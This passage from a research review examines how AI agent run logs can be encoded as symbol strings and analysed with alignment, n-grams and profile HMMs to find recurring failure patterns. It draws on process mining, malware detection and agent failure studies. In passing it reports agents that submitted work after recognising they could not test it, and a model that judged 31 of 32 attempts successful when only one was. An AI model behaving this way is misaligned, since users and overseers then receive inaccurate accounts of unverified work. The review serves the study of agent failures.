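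Liu and colleagues give some commands different letters depending on when they occur. Running a Python script counts as localising before the first patch and as validating after it. The same rule applies to creating a test file, while editing any other file always counts as patching. Submission gets no letter. Using timing seems to capture a step's purpose better than a fixed list of commands would, but it also counts opening a test file after a patch as validation, even though the agent has run nothing.

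They applied this to 4,000 runs, in which two harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands, were each run with four models on the same 500 software issues. A program then shortened each string by replacing repeats with a count. In one run, SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3 took six localising steps, made one edit and submitted. The shortened string, L₆P, makes it obvious that the agent skipped validation, though its patch was correct. Under Deng's rule, the submission in that run would be a V.

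Liu and colleagues also searched the shortened strings for ordered subsequences that many runs share. Runs that resolved the issue often went through localising, patching and validating in order, while unsuccessful runs repeated phases and backtracked more. This is probably the closest that work on agent logs has come to sequence alignment, since a subsequence can skip phases, but the method has no log-odds scores or position-specific probabilities.

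### Counting short patterns in three agents

Bouzenia and Pradel took 40 runs from each of three repair agents (RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands), with about ten successes per agent. They labelled the actions partly by tool name and partly by hand, then counted 4-grams (sequences of four consecutive labels). Failed RepairAgent runs had many repeats of "generate fix". Failed OpenHands runs had more cycles of exploring and searching, or of testing and fixing with nothing in between. Repeated searches with no follow-up appeared in all three agents.

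These findings are suggestive, but Bouzenia and Pradel left out the 8.3% of actions that fitted no label, which weakens the strings in two ways. Removing a step makes its neighbours adjacent, which can create a 4-gram that never happened. The omission also removed a direct sign of failure, because some of the omitted steps were actions that AutoCodeRover had failed to parse, and its failing runs contained many such errors.

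The other weakness is that the same labels can describe different behaviour in different agents. RepairAgent requires tests after each fix, so a row of "generate fix" labels probably means patches that the harness tested and rejected. In AutoCodeRover, whose normal workflow has no testing step, the same row means untested patches. "Finishes without a test" is also a design choice in AutoCodeRover but may be a mistake in OpenHands.

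### Five symbols and an ordinary HMM

Li and Wang (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, came closest to the statistical side of the proposal. They gave eight agents 159 programs and asked them to prove that each program met its specification, using the Lean proof language. They labeled each of the 114,662 tool calls with one of five symbols: read, write, build, a query to the Lean language server (which reports on the state of a proof), and other. They then fitted a five-state hidden Markov model to the pooled runs.

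This was an ordinary HMM, not a profile HMM. Its states represent phases of work, such as reading or drafting with occasional builds, rather than positions in a motif. An agent can return to any state at any time. They chose five states because larger models gave unstable results across restarts of the fitting.

The phases differ a lot between agents. Claude Opus 5.5, which proved 73% of the programs, spent 16% of its calls on reading, while GLM 5.3, which proved 10%, spent 53%. After a reading phase, Opus 5.5 moved on to drafting 97% of the time and GLM 5.3 only 43%. GPT-6 Sol made the same move 98% of the time but proved only 19% of the programs, so these rates alone don't show that failing to move on to drafting is a failure motif. The model distinguishes the agents better than it explains their failures, and Li and Wang didn't fit it to failed and successful runs separately.

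They also went back to the logs to see which files each agent had opened, because all reads share one symbol, whether the agent is opening the right files or the wrong ones. Of the files that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accessed in one specialised library, only 10.5% contained anything its finished proofs cited. A guidance file with a map of useful lemmas, proof templates and other advice raised this to 43.2%, and the agent solved 34 of the 142 programs it had failed before. The guidance did more than direct the agent's reading, so the gain may have several causes.

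### What finer labels cost

A larger alphabet is one remedy. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called Act-ONOMY, with 10 actions that divide into 46 sub-actions and 120 detailed labels. A language model applies the labels to phrases in both the agent's reasoning and its actions, so one turn can produce several symbols, and a ten-turn run in the paper has 33.

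In one failed SWE-agent run, the labels show the agent concluding that its change had worked, planning a test, recognising that it couldn't run one, and submitting. A log of commands would show only an edit and a submission. Gao and colleagues then checked 32 more runs and found that an agent recognised such a limit and submitted anyway in 4 of 16 unresolved runs and 1 of 16 resolved ones. The behaviour was more common in unresolved runs, as expected of a failure motif, but five runs are far too few to establish one.

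Finer labels are also harder to apply consistently. Two people labelled the same 90 quotations from runs, and Gao and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Level of label | Same label | Kappa | Chance of agreeing on four labels in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 86% | 0.81 | 54% |
| 46 sub-actions | 48% | 0.44 | 5% |
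| 120 detailed labels | 30% | 0.27 | 0.8% |

The last column assumes that disagreements are independent. At the finest level, two people reading the same four steps would almost never write the same string, so a program searching for exact matches would miss a motif even in two identical runs if different people had labelled them. Language models agreed with one another much more (0.65 for three models at the finest level, on phrases that all three had picked out), but their agreement with a human was only about 0.3. Using one model for all the labelling would therefore make the strings more consistent but not more accurate.

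Larger alphabets also need more data. There are 256 possible 4-grams with four letters, 4,096 with eight and about 207 million with 120. Bouzenia and Pradel's 120 runs contain at most about 2,460 4-grams in total, which is fewer than the 4,096 possible with eight letters. Deng estimates that reliable work with a four-letter alphabet takes about 1,500 runs for 3-grams and 5,000 for 4-grams.

A profile HMM is less demanding because it treats positions separately. For a motif with ten positions, it has 30 free symbol probabilities with four letters and 1,190 with 120. A substitution matrix grows faster, from 10 scores to 7,260. One compromise, which nobody seems to have tried, would be to use Act-ONOMY's hierarchy to give partial credit when two detailed labels differ but fall under the same action.

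At the other extreme, most matches in a small alphabet carry little information. In Deng's data, X makes up 46.6% of all steps, E 37.5%, P 12.6% and V 3.3%. A match can score at most 1.1 bits for X and 1.4 for E, against 4.9 for V. Averaged over all steps, the maximum is about 1.6 bits, compared with 4.3 for 20 equally common symbols. A motif in this alphabet has to be long or contain a V to stand out from chance, and the whole collection has only 99 Vs.

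### Comparing steps without an alphabet

Researchers could also skip the letters and score each pair of steps by similarity of meaning. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Gulluk and Gevaert did this with reasoning steps in medical question answering, and aligned the vectors by dynamic time warping. The rule resembles the one for global alignment, with distances in place of scores:

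```
D(i, j) = distance(a_i, b_j)
          + the smallest of D(i-1, j-1), D(i-1, j), D(i, j-1)
```

The alignment has no gaps, so a step with no counterpart has to share one with its neighbours. Five reads in a row can therefore all match a single read while adding little distance, which would suit agents because they repeat steps. But an unrelated detour still adds its full distance to the total, and finding motifs requires a method that can ignore detours.

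When Gulluk and Gevaert rewarded a model for resembling the reference reasoning in this sense, mean accuracy rose from 65.9% to 68.9%. A reward based on Needleman–Wunsch alignment also helped, but adding it to time warping gave no further improvement. They were training the model to imitate a known good answer, so the result is little evidence about whether these methods can find an unknown bad pattern in agent logs.

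Embeddings would avoid many arbitrary decisions about labels, but they measure similarity of wording and topic as well as purpose. Two steps that mention the same file may get similar vectors although one reads it and the other deletes it, while a web agent's check and a coding agent's check may get very different ones. Advani's detectors had this problem when they moved from airline to retail tasks. Log-odds scores would also need a new basis, because a vector has no simple background frequency like "20% of steps are reads". A researcher could cluster the vectors and use the cluster numbers as letters, but would then have to choose how many letters to have again.

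### "Your Agent Has a Genome"

Deng's study takes the comparison with genetics furthest, at least in its vocabulary. It covers 347 runs of DunCrew, an agent system that works on a user's own computer, over eight days in March and April 2026. The tasks included software development, web search and document writing. Every run used the same model, Qwen-3.6-plus-preview, and 321 of them (92.5%) succeeded.

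A program assigned most of the letters by fixed rules. It first checked for V, which covers rereading something the agent has just written, running a test after a write, or retrying a tool immediately after an error. Of the remaining steps, reading or searching somewhere new was labeled X, and any other tool call was labeled E. The P labels came from the model's own reports, because planning doesn't appear in the tool calls.

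Some of these choices are questionable. A retry after an error isn't really a check, and an agent that keeps retrying a broken command may be failing. P also covers reflection after an error, so a high share of P may partly result from earlier errors.

Deng then counted 2-grams and 3-grams and compared success rates. Deng flagged P-X-P, in which the agent plans, explores, and plans again without executing anything. Of the 42 runs with this pattern, 83.3% succeeded, compared with 93.8% of the runs without it. Deng reports that it is the only 3-gram with a statistically significant harmful effect, but that claim depends on how many patterns the test corrects for. P steps in general were the best predictor of failure, making up 23.4% of steps in failed runs and 11.9% in successful ones. Deng thinks the agent has to plan again because it fails to use what it has found, but difficult tasks may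 simply require more planning.

The other main finding was that V directly followed E only 2.1% of the time, which Deng calls a "systemic verification deficit". But V followed P 22.5% of the time, and the published rates imply that roughly three-quarters of all V steps came directly after a plan. Some of those V steps may be checks on earlier work with a planning step in between, and others may be retries. A 2-gram covers only adjacent steps, so it misses such delayed checks, which an alignment with gaps could capture.

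A more basic problem with the data is that most of the strings come from an agent that was receiving advice about its own string. For 246 of the 347 runs, Deng had switched on a program called Governor, which reads the string after every step and warns the agent about patterns such as too much exploration. Some of the published counts also can't describe the same strings. Governor's warning about 12 or more X steps in a row reportedly fired in 146 runs, but only 143 runs are listed as containing even three in a row.

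### Do the patterns replicate in SWE-agent?

To compare systems, Deng proposes an adapter, a rule that maps every action of a new system to exactly one of the four letters. Actions that gather information become X, those that change something become E, those that validate become V, and turns without a tool call become P. Deng wrote an adapter for SWE-agent and applied it to 2,000 public runs with three sizes of Llama model. In 16.9% of these runs, the agent resolved the issue. Deng concludes that two of the paper's three core findings, the lack of verification and "exploration spirals", replicate.

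| Pattern | DunCrew | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| V directly after E | After 2.1% of E steps; all 20 runs with E-V succeeded | After 54.2% of E steps in resolved runs, 28.1% in unresolved |
| Long exploration | X-X-X in 143 runs, 94.4% successful | Longest X streak averages 4.8 steps in resolved runs, 11.0 in unresolved |
| Repeated execution | E-E-E in 97 runs, 95.9% successful | E-E-E-E 0.8 times per resolved run, 4.9 per unresolved |
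| Mean length | 8.8 steps if successful, 7.1 if failed | 16.0 steps if resolved, 30.1 if unresolved |
| P-X-P | In 42 runs, 83.3% successful | Cannot occur |

Verification after execution is associated with success in both systems, but the rates are so different that they can hardly measure the same thing. Deng attributes the difference to DunCrew's separate "Critic", which checks work implicitly, so that part of DunCrew's verification never enters the string. The DunCrew evidence is also thin. With an overall success rate of 92.5%, 20 successes out of 20 would happen by chance about a fifth of the time, and the correlation between success and having any V step was not statistically significant.

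The SWE-agent difference is larger, but submission inflates it. Based on the average lengths and letter shares, a resolved run has about seven E steps, so one submission straight after an edit would add about 15 percentage points to its rate. That could explain up to 15 of the 26 points between the groups, if most resolved runs ended this way and few unresolved ones did. By the same averages, unresolved runs contain slightly more V steps than resolved ones (about 4.7 against 4.0) but are nearly twice as long. Deng's discussion gives different rates, 28.1% and 13.5%, but the difference is in the same direction. The association is probably real, but it is weaker than the headline difference.

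Exploration spirals don't replicate, since long exploration goes with failure in SWE-agent and, if anything, with success in DunCrew. Deng lists the spirals among the findings that carry over, despite calling sustained exploration in DunCrew "neutral or mildly positive". Even streaks of 8 to 12 X steps changed DunCrew's success rate by less than one point. In both systems, exploration tends to be followed by more exploration, but that isn't a failure pattern.

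The link between repeated execution and outcome also reverses between SWE-agent and DunCrew. Unresolved SWE-agent runs contain six times as many E-E-E-E stretches as resolved ones, and their greater length would explain only a factor of two. The adapter uses E for different actions in the two systems. In SWE-agent, an E is a file edit, so the stretch means repeated edits without a test. In DunCrew, an E may be a command, a message to another service or a page of a document, and a row of them often means that the work is going well.

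P-X-P, the one pattern that Deng flagged as harmful, couldn't be tested because SWE-agent requires a command in every turn, so P is 0% of its steps. Gao and colleagues did find a substantial amount of planning when they labelled the reasoning text of 100 SWE-agent runs, but it happens within turns that Deng's adapter labelled by their commands.

### The before-and-after test

Deng also reports that Governor works. Success rose from 88.1% in the 101 runs before Deng introduced it to 94.3% in the 246 runs after, while average token use fell by 44%. But Deng didn't assign runs at random. The earlier runs come from four days and the later runs from the days that followed, and Deng acknowledges that the user's tasks or habits may have changed. Changes to the model's instructions can't explain the improvement, because the instructions stayed fixed.

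The improvement in success is based on 12 failures before and 14 after. The overall difference is not significant (3.1, against a threshold of 3.84) under the cautious chi-square test that Governor uses to decide whether its individual rules help. Runs that received a warning succeeded more often than those that didn't (96.4% against 86.8%), but a run has to last long enough to trigger a warning, and longer DunCrew runs succeed more often anyway.

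Liu and colleagues tested a similar monitor more carefully. They selected 86 cases in which SWE-agent's runs stayed problematic over several attempts, then ran them again with warnings. The share of issues resolved rose by 11.9% on average. Because the cases had been problematic repeatedly, the improvement is less likely to be due to an unlucky first attempt.

### Has anyone gone on to alignment?

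No published study appears to have aligned failing runs from several agent systems and built a profile HMM from them. Existing work has used n-grams, common subsequences and ordinary HMMs, and some other studies have learned finite-state machines from runs. Deng uses terms from genomics but not its search tools, and the paper's six proposals for future research don't include alignment.

Deng's early experiments give some reason to doubt that four letters are enough. A model that predicts each letter from the one before it fitted failed and successful runs about equally well (p = 0.51). The best anomaly detector reached an F1 score of 0.17, where 1 means catching every failure with no false alarms. With only 26 failures, either a poor alphabet or a lack of data could explain these results.

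The 4,000 runs that Liu and colleagues collected look like a better place to start, because they cover eight pairings of harness and model on the same tasks, all labelled by the same rule. A first attempt at alignment would need to split the letter V into two, one for passing checks and one for failing checks, and give submission its own letter. It should also repeat the search with a second, independently designed alphabet, because a motif that appears under only one encoding may be a product of the labels.

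## How well did these tools work when other fields borrowed them?

People in other fields have applied biologists' sequence tools to records of behaviour for more than 20 years. Offices, hospital teams and malicious programs produce logs much like an agent's. These logs are ordered lists of actions that vary in length and contain a lot of irrelevant detail. The tools gave useful results on some of these logs but were almost useless on others.

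### Office procedures

Process mining is the study of how organisations work, using the event logs that their software keeps. Analysts usually have a program draw a flowchart from the log. Bose and van der Aalst (2010), drawing on work with more than 100 organisations, reported in *Trace Alignment in Process Mining* that real procedures were less orderly than they had expected and that the flowcharts were often too tangled to read. They proposed aligning the cases instead, with one row for each case.

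A step that nearly every case shares almost fills its column, and these nearly full columns together form the backbone of the procedure. Without a rulebook or flowchart, an analyst can see that a case skipped a usual step if it has a gap in one of these columns, or that it contained an unusual step if it has an entry in a nearly empty column.

In *Process Diagnostics Using Trace Alignment*, Bose and van der Aalst (2011) tested the method on an artificial log of telephone repairs and two real logs. One real log contained 2,075 requests for building permits in a Dutch municipality. In one group of similar requests, the alignment showed one that never went to the fire department and another in which officials prepared a decision without first verifying the contents. The other real log covered 210 changes of tenant at a rental agency. In one case, the agency had to find a new tenant twice because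 the first one didn't pay.

The unverified decision resembles the error in the three invented agent runs. A missing check is hard to search for because there is no symbol to match. In an alignment, it appears as a gap in a column that the other rows fill, if most of those rows come from cases where someone did the check. An alignment made only of failing runs might not have that column.

These case studies demonstrate the tools rather than test them. Bose and van der Aalst give no rate of missed deviations or false alarms, and a person had to read the alignment and decide what mattered. Some unusual sequences looked wrong but were harmless. For example, the rental agency once offered a flat before the final inspection, but it registered the new tenant only after the inspection.

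They also sorted each log's cases into four to six clusters and aligned each cluster separately, so each alignment covered cases that were already similar. Most cases were short, too, and the permit log averages fewer than six events per case.

### Long cases, loops and steps without a fixed place

*When Process Mining Meets Bioinformatics* (Bose and van der Aalst, 2011) lists four reasons office logs are harder to align than proteins: the cases vary more, their lengths differ more, they contain loops, and some activities run concurrently, so their order isn't fixed. Agent logs probably have all of these problems, except perhaps concurrency in the strict sense.

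Length is the easiest problem to deal with. One of Bose and van der Aalst's logs had 223 cases with an average of 47 steps, but five cases had more than 250. An alignment is at least as wide as its longest row, so those five would have filled it with gaps. Bose and van der Aalst recommend removing such cases, though they warn that this may be wrong for someone looking for deviations. It would be a poor choice for agents because unresolved runs in Deng's SWE-agent data were nearly twice as long as resolved ones, so a limit on length would remove failures more often than successes.

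Loops cause a subtler error. Suppose one agent goes through a cycle of editing and failing a test twice before it submits, and another goes through it once. With E for an edit, F for a failing test and S for submission, there are three equally good ways to align the runs:

```
First run              E  F  E  F  S

Second run, option 1   E  F  -  -  S
Second run, option 2   -  -  E  F  S
Second run, option 3   E  -  -  F  S
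```

Each option has three matches and one gap of two symbols, so even an affine gap penalty gives them all the same score. The third option pairs the edit with one cycle and the failing test with another, which makes no sense as an account of what the agent did. Bose and van der Aalst found splits like this in their alignments. They suggest first detecting repeated blocks and replacing each with a single symbol, much as Liu and colleagues shortened their strings of agent phases.

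Some steps have no fixed place in the sequence. In the telephone repairs, staff could inform the customer at several points, so the alignment spread this activity over several columns and pushed its neighbours out of line. Bose and van der Aalst fixed this by removing the activity, aligning everything else and then reinserting it. They measured misalignment in eight example cases by how far repeated blocks were from their proper counterparts. The score was 53 at first, 46 after they shifted blocks to close gaps, and 0 after they removed and reinserted the activity.

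This would be harder to do with agents. The procedure identifies an activity as wandering if it appears in different columns but no more than once per case unless it is part of a loop. A coding agent may read files 20 times in one run.

There is also no standard table of scores for office activities, so Bose and van der Aalst estimated scores from the log itself. (Sociologists who align career histories have long disputed what such scores mean.) Their score for an inserted step depends on the step and what comes just before it, which seems especially useful for agents. In a repair shop, for instance, analysing the defect is normal after registration but not after the repair has started. An aligner for agents could heavily penalise inserting a passing test after an edit and lightly penalise inserting a read. That would help separate agents that rechecked their work from agents that didn't,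 even with only two runs to compare.

### Correcting an alignment after the fact

Bose and van der Aalst used progressive alignment, which never revises an early decision. *Process-oriented Iterative Multiple Alignment for Medical Process Mining* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2017) identifies two further faults in the usual version. Each merge is based only on the sequences being merged, although the right choice may depend on all the others. And if the program compares every pair of cases to decide the merge order, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of cases.

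The method begins by quickly and roughly aligning the cases in random or nearly random order. It then removes one case at a time and realigns it with the rest. The score is the number of columns in which two rows differ, added up over every pair of rows, and realigning never makes it worse. When realigning single cases no longer improves the score, the program removes and realigns whole groups.

On three sets of hospital data, the final alignments scored about 0.5–2% better than those from the older method. On two artificial logs of 1,000 cases each, the improvement was 12–17%. The new method overtook the old one's score 2 to 11 times faster on the hospital data and about 100 to 180 times faster on the artificial logs. The speed comparison slightly favors the new method, because Chen and colleagues used a version of the old method that computes a full alignment score for every pair. Bose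 and van der Aalst had already switched to a comparison that needs less computation.

Even a gain of 1% changed what the alignment appeared to show. Chen and colleagues studied 122 examinations of injured patients in a trauma centre, which people had coded by hand from video. Following common practice, they hid columns that few cases shared, in this case fewer than 5%. The older alignment had scattered some neck examinations over several of these sparse columns, so the number of patients who seemed to have had one was 4.1% too low. The alignment error made it look as if staff had skipped a check, which is the mistake to avoid with agents.

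The better alignment also showed medical teams feeling the patient's head during the examination of the back, which the researchers hadn't expected. The teams were in fact holding the head to protect the neck while they rolled the patient over. As in the rental agency, the alignment showed something unusual, and someone who knew the work had to judge whether it was a fault.

The hardest test was a log from a Dutch hospital, with 833 cases and 249 types of activity. Cases averaged 177 activities, with a standard deviation of 218. Chen and colleagues estimated that the older method would need 14 days, while theirs produced an alignment in about five hours. But that alignment was 17,987 columns wide. The log contains 147,830 activities, so about 99% of the cells are gaps. The alignment is this wide partly because each column may hold only one type of activity. Even so, it's hard to see how anyone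 could find a backbone in it. The medical case study used the trauma data instead.

### Families of viruses

The precedent for borrowing profile HMMs is malware detection. A metamorphic virus rewrites its code each time it spreads, so that a scanner can't recognise it by a fixed string of bytes. It may swap an instruction for an equivalent one, insert code that does nothing, or change the order of its subroutines. All the versions do the same thing but look different, which is also roughly true of a failure motif in different agents.

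Attaluri, McGhee and Stamp built a profile HMM for each of several virus construction kits, which are programs that generate many variants of a virus (*Profile hidden Markov models and metamorphic virus detection*, 2009). They called the results encouraging but said several problems stood in the way of practical use. McGhee had earlier prepared alignments for this work, using one symbol for each type of processor instruction, and reported early error rates for three kits (*Pairwise Alignment of Metamorphic Computer Viruses*, 2007).

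For two of the kits, VCL32 and PS-MPC, the models made no errors, although the alignments drew on only 10 and 30 viruses. The third kit, NGVCK, was harder: with the threshold low enough to catch every virus, the model also flagged 17% of harmless files. With a higher threshold, it missed 1% of the viruses and still flagged 6.8% of harmless files, which would be 680 false alarms on a computer with 10,000 clean files. Kuriakose and Vinod later wrote that the published detector had failed on NGVCK, which is harsher than these early figures suggest.

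The main difference is that NGVCK shuffles subroutines and the other two kits don't. An alignment can insert gaps but can't reorder symbols. If one virus has block A before block B and another has B before A, the alignment can match only one of the blocks and must set the other against gaps. If two viruses have the same ten subroutines in random order, only about four of the subroutines can line up on average.

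McGhee tested this by rearranging the subroutines into a matching order before alignment. Alignments of NGVCK viruses were mostly gaps without that step. Rearranging raised a measure of how much of the alignment consists of symbols to almost 70% for groups of ten viruses, though it fell slowly as the groups grew. An encoder for agent runs could similarly group steps that belong to one subtask, but it would first have to identify where each subtask begins and ends.

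### Recording what a program does

A virus can also be recognised by its behaviour. *Behavior-based Malware Analysis using Profile Hidden Markov Models* (Ravi, Balakrishnan and Venkatesh, 2013) used reports on what malware did when it ran to try to sort new samples into known families. *Malware Detection Using Dynamic Birthmarks* (Vemparala, Di Troia and colleagues, 2019) compared this kind of evidence directly with evidence from code.

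They ran malware from seven families in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and recorded its API calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things such as open a file. The 36 most common calls made up at least 99.8% of the total in every family, so for the profile HMMs they gave each of these a symbol and put everything else under "other". They trained ordinary HMMs on the code and on the recorded calls, and profile HMMs on the calls only. The table gives the AUROC for telling each family from 20 harmless programs:

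| Family | Ordinary HMM, code | Ordinary HMM, calls | Profile HMM, 5 examples | Profile HMM, 10 examples | Examples when AUROC reached 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cridex | 0.596 | 0.964 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 10 |
| Harebot | 0.622 | 0.974 | 0.875 | 0.952 | 15 |
| Security Shield | 0.676 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.964 | 15 |
| SmartHdd | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.812 | 0.905 | 20 |
| Winwebsec | 0.835 | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 15 |
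| Zbot | 0.847 | 0.990 | 0.915 | 0.970 | 15 |
| Zeroaccess | 0.923 | 0.979 | 0.905 | 0.988 | 30 |

Switching from code to recorded calls raised the average for ordinary HMMs from 0.79 to 0.98. Vemparala and colleagues attribute this to virus writers being able to change a program's code more easily than its calls. Junk code that never runs doesn't appear in a recording, and a subroutine moved elsewhere in the file still has to run at the same point in the program. The order of calls is much harder to disguise because it is part of how the program does its job.

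The same explanation accounts for a reversal between the two kinds of model. Vemparala and colleagues note that the earlier profile HMMs had done significantly worse on code than ordinary HMMs trained on the same data. A profile HMM records what usually happens at each position, which helps only if the positions mean something. When blocks move around, the extra detail makes the model worse.

The perfect scores in the last column call for some caution. Vemparala and colleagues increased the number of training examples until the AUROC reached 1 and then stopped, so they chose the setting by looking at the result. The scores also didn't rise steadily. Security Shield's went from 0.988 with five examples to 0.964 with ten and 1 with fifteen. With ten examples, the profile HMM beat the ordinary HMM on only three of the seven families, though the ordinary HMMs had 40 or 80 examples. The test also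 used only 20 harmless programs, several of them card and board games, and a detector with no false alarms on 20 programs could still have an actual false-alarm rate of up to 14%.

Still, ten examples gave an average AUROC of 0.97. If agent failures behaved like this, the same tools could find rare ones. Agent logs also record behaviour, the kind of data that did better in this comparison. However, malware from one family has to make its calls in a certain order to work, while an agent can usually read files, run tests and make notes in many orders and still reach the same mistake.

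### Mixing in harmless material

A virus writer can make malicious code harder to detect by diluting it with other code. Vemparala and colleagues describe an experimental worm, MWOR, that relies mainly on inserting dead code, which they consider one of the more effective ways to evade an HMM trained on code. Kuriakose and Vinod note that MWOR escaped such a detector when its makers padded it with subroutines from harmless programs.

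If a detector judges a file by its average score per instruction, padding a worm with code from harmless programs lowers that score. For example, if the worm's own code averages +0.5 bits per instruction and the padding averages −0.5, a file with equal amounts of each averages zero, although every malicious instruction is still there.

Agent runs have this problem even when no one is trying to hide anything, because most steps in a failed run are ordinary work. Local alignment avoids this problem if the steps of a motif are close together. If ordinary steps separate them, the model needs insert states that penalize long interruptions only lightly, which also makes chance matches more common.

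Recorded calls leave out padding that never runs, but a program's writer could add needless calls that do run. Vemparala and colleagues didn't test this and suggest doing so in future work.

### Stolen accounts and social bots

In 2003, Coull and colleagues used alignment to detect masqueraders, people who have taken over someone else's computer account. Their method compares the commands typed in a session with the owner's earlier commands and treats a poor alignment as suspicious. Huang and Stamp tried profile HMMs for the same task in 2011. Here the model describes the normal user rather than the attack, so it can flag an intruder who uses new methods, but it will also flag the owner when they start a new project. A model of an agent's successful runs would have the same strength and weakness.

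Cresci and colleagues applied the idea to automated accounts on social media. Their "digital DNA" method assigns a letter to each type of action, such as a post, a reply or a repost, so that an account's history becomes a string. They then look for long stretches that many accounts share. Ordinary users rarely do the same things in the same order for long, so a long shared stretch suggests that one program is running all the accounts.

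This method looks for exact shared stretches of actions and does not allow gaps. That makes it fast, but an operator could break up the stretches by adding a few random actions. It also detects a common controller rather than bad behaviour, so two runs of the same coding agent would share long stretches whether or not they failed.

### What the successful cases had in common

| Sequences | What kept the steps in order | Result |
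|---|---|---|
| VCL32 and PS-MPC viruses, code | One generator, which leaves blocks in place | No errors in early tests |
| NGVCK viruses, code | Nothing: the generator shuffles blocks | Mostly gaps until McGhee restored the order |
| Seven malware families, recorded calls | The job that each program has to do | AUROC of 1 after tuning, against 20 harmless programs |
| Permits and rentals | A procedure that staff follow | Clear backbone within clusters |
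| Dutch hospital | Apparently very little | About 99% gaps |

A shared order seems to matter most. A common origin isn't enough without it, since NGVCK viruses all come from one generator and still aligned badly. A common origin isn't always necessary either, since building permit applications align well without one because officials follow the same steps. However, every successful profile HMM here described sequences with a common source. These fields offer no precedent for a profile HMM of one kind of mistake made by independently built systems.

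The harness may be the strongest source of shared order in agent logs. For example, RepairAgent requires tests after each fix, so all its runs will line up around that cycle, whether they succeed or fail. An alignment of runs from a single harness could therefore look excellent but reveal only the workflow its developers wrote. Aligning runs from several harnesses would avoid this, but the alignment would probably be much worse, and any shared motif is likely to be short.

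The successful cases also had a stable set of symbols. Windows defines the API calls, and the municipality's software names the activities, so each symbol means the same thing throughout the data. Agents with different tools have no shared list, and labels added afterwards can hide differences, as "generate fix" did in the study by Bouzenia and Pradel. For agents that work in a terminal, researchers could copy the malware approach and record which files each agent opens and which programs it runs, whatever its tools are called. This would give different harnesses the same symbols without manual labeling. The record would leave out the agent's reasoning, so it couldn't show why the agent opened a file.

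## Do the same failures recur across models and harnesses?

Profiling one kind of mistake across several agent systems makes sense only if those systems make the same mistakes. They do when mistakes are described broadly, but most precisely described mistakes have been found in only one system, partly because of how researchers looked for them.

### Broad categories recur

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on 54 benchmarks and audited cases in which leading models had failed hard tasks. Two people independently labelled 200 failed runs using a set of 12 failure modes, with fairly good agreement (a kappa of 0.66). Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled 6,028 runs from 45 benchmarks, but agreed less closely with the human labels (a kappa of 0.51). The runs came from three models, each tested in its own company's harness and in Terminus-2, which works with any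 company's models.

Wrong factual answers, bugs in algorithms and failures on hidden tests were the leading modes for all three models, whatever the harness. However, these modes describe outcomes, not sequences of steps, so their recurrence is little help to someone searching for motifs. The labels were also unreliable for six of the 12 modes, which had a kappa below 0.5 and which Shi and colleagues pooled under "Others".

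Some shared failures may be caused by faulty tasks. Human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest tasks in the collection as broken. Four of these came from the GAIA2 benchmark and depended on simulated events that never happened, so every run timed out regardless of what the agent did. A search for shared patterns would find these timeouts in every run, even though the agents didn't cause them.

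*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared a large model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones on command-line tasks. A judge model (GPT-5) sorted the failed runs into a fixed list of failure modes. Repeating steps, disobeying the specification and weak verification were among the most frequent for all three models, and the small models did each of them more often. One small model, Tmax-9B, is a further-trained version of the other, Qwen3.5-9B, so the comparison is narrower than one between three unrelated models.

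These modes are closer to behaviour, and a string of symbols could show at least the repetition. But a label like "weak verification" can cover different problems. An agent that never checks its work and an agent that checks but mistakes a failure for a success both verify weakly, but their runs would produce different strings. In a separate test, Suvarna and colleagues asked each model to pick out a successful attempt from 32 finished ones. GLM-5.2 achieved 53% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, while the small models achieved 28–31%. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of its 32 attempts successful when only one was.

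### Specific errors mostly don't

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, looked at failures in much finer detail. They tested 22 configurations, which combined 15 models with seven harnesses. Their system, ProbeAgent, works in three stages:

1. A language model takes a benchmark task that the agent has failed and builds new tasks from it, each with its own grader. ProbeAgent keeps a task only if a reference solution passes, doing nothing fails, and a separate reviewing model finds no fault.
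2. When the agent fails a new task, a language model writes an explanation. It names the wrong or missing action, the stage of the task, the condition that triggered the error and what the agent should have done.
3. ProbeAgent turns the explanations into embeddings, links those that are similar, and splits the result into groups.

The splitting rule requires the average similarity between members of a group to exceed, by a set margin, the similarity between any member and the closest failure outside the group. Without such a rule, failures that have little in common end up in the same group through chains of small resemblances.

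The search produced 1,244 failures, which fell into 565 groups:

| Group contains | Groups |
|---|---|
| One failure | 361 |
| Several failures, all from one configuration | 177 |
| Failures from two configurations | 22 |
| Failures from three or more configurations | 5 |

Only 27 groups (4.8%) contain failures from more than one configuration. A group with one failure can't span configurations, so a fairer figure is 27 of the 204 groups with at least two failures, or 13%, which is still very low. Two failures picked at random from the collection would come from different configurations 93% of the time, so nearly all 204 groups would span configurations if grouping were unrelated to which agent failed.

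However, the study's design makes shared failures look rarer than they probably are. Each configuration had its own search, which built new tasks around that agent's failures, sometimes to make it repeat the same error. The agent usually tried each task three times, and other agents mostly didn't get those tasks. Many of the 177 single-configuration groups may therefore contain one agent repeatedly failing the same task or a close copy.

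The descriptions also keep details that a motif would leave out. In one shared group of four failures, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8-Max had to produce a JSON file but kept researching until the run ended. An agent that did the same when asked for a spreadsheet could easily be placed in another group. Another shared error, found in GPT-5.4-nano, GLM-5 and GLM-5.2, was to keep planning a necessary call without ever making it. Both errors could be written as sequences of steps. In a third group, with 11 failures, agents left stray files outside the permitted location. This error depends more on where files end up than on the order of steps.

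How many groups are shared also depends on the margin in the splitting rule:

| Splitting rule | Failures | Groups | Shared groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 961 | 23 | 4 |
| Margin of 0.02 | 1,244 | 565 | 27 |
| Margin of 0.05 | 1,244 | 659 | 13 |
| Margin of 0.20 | 961 | 665 | 0 |

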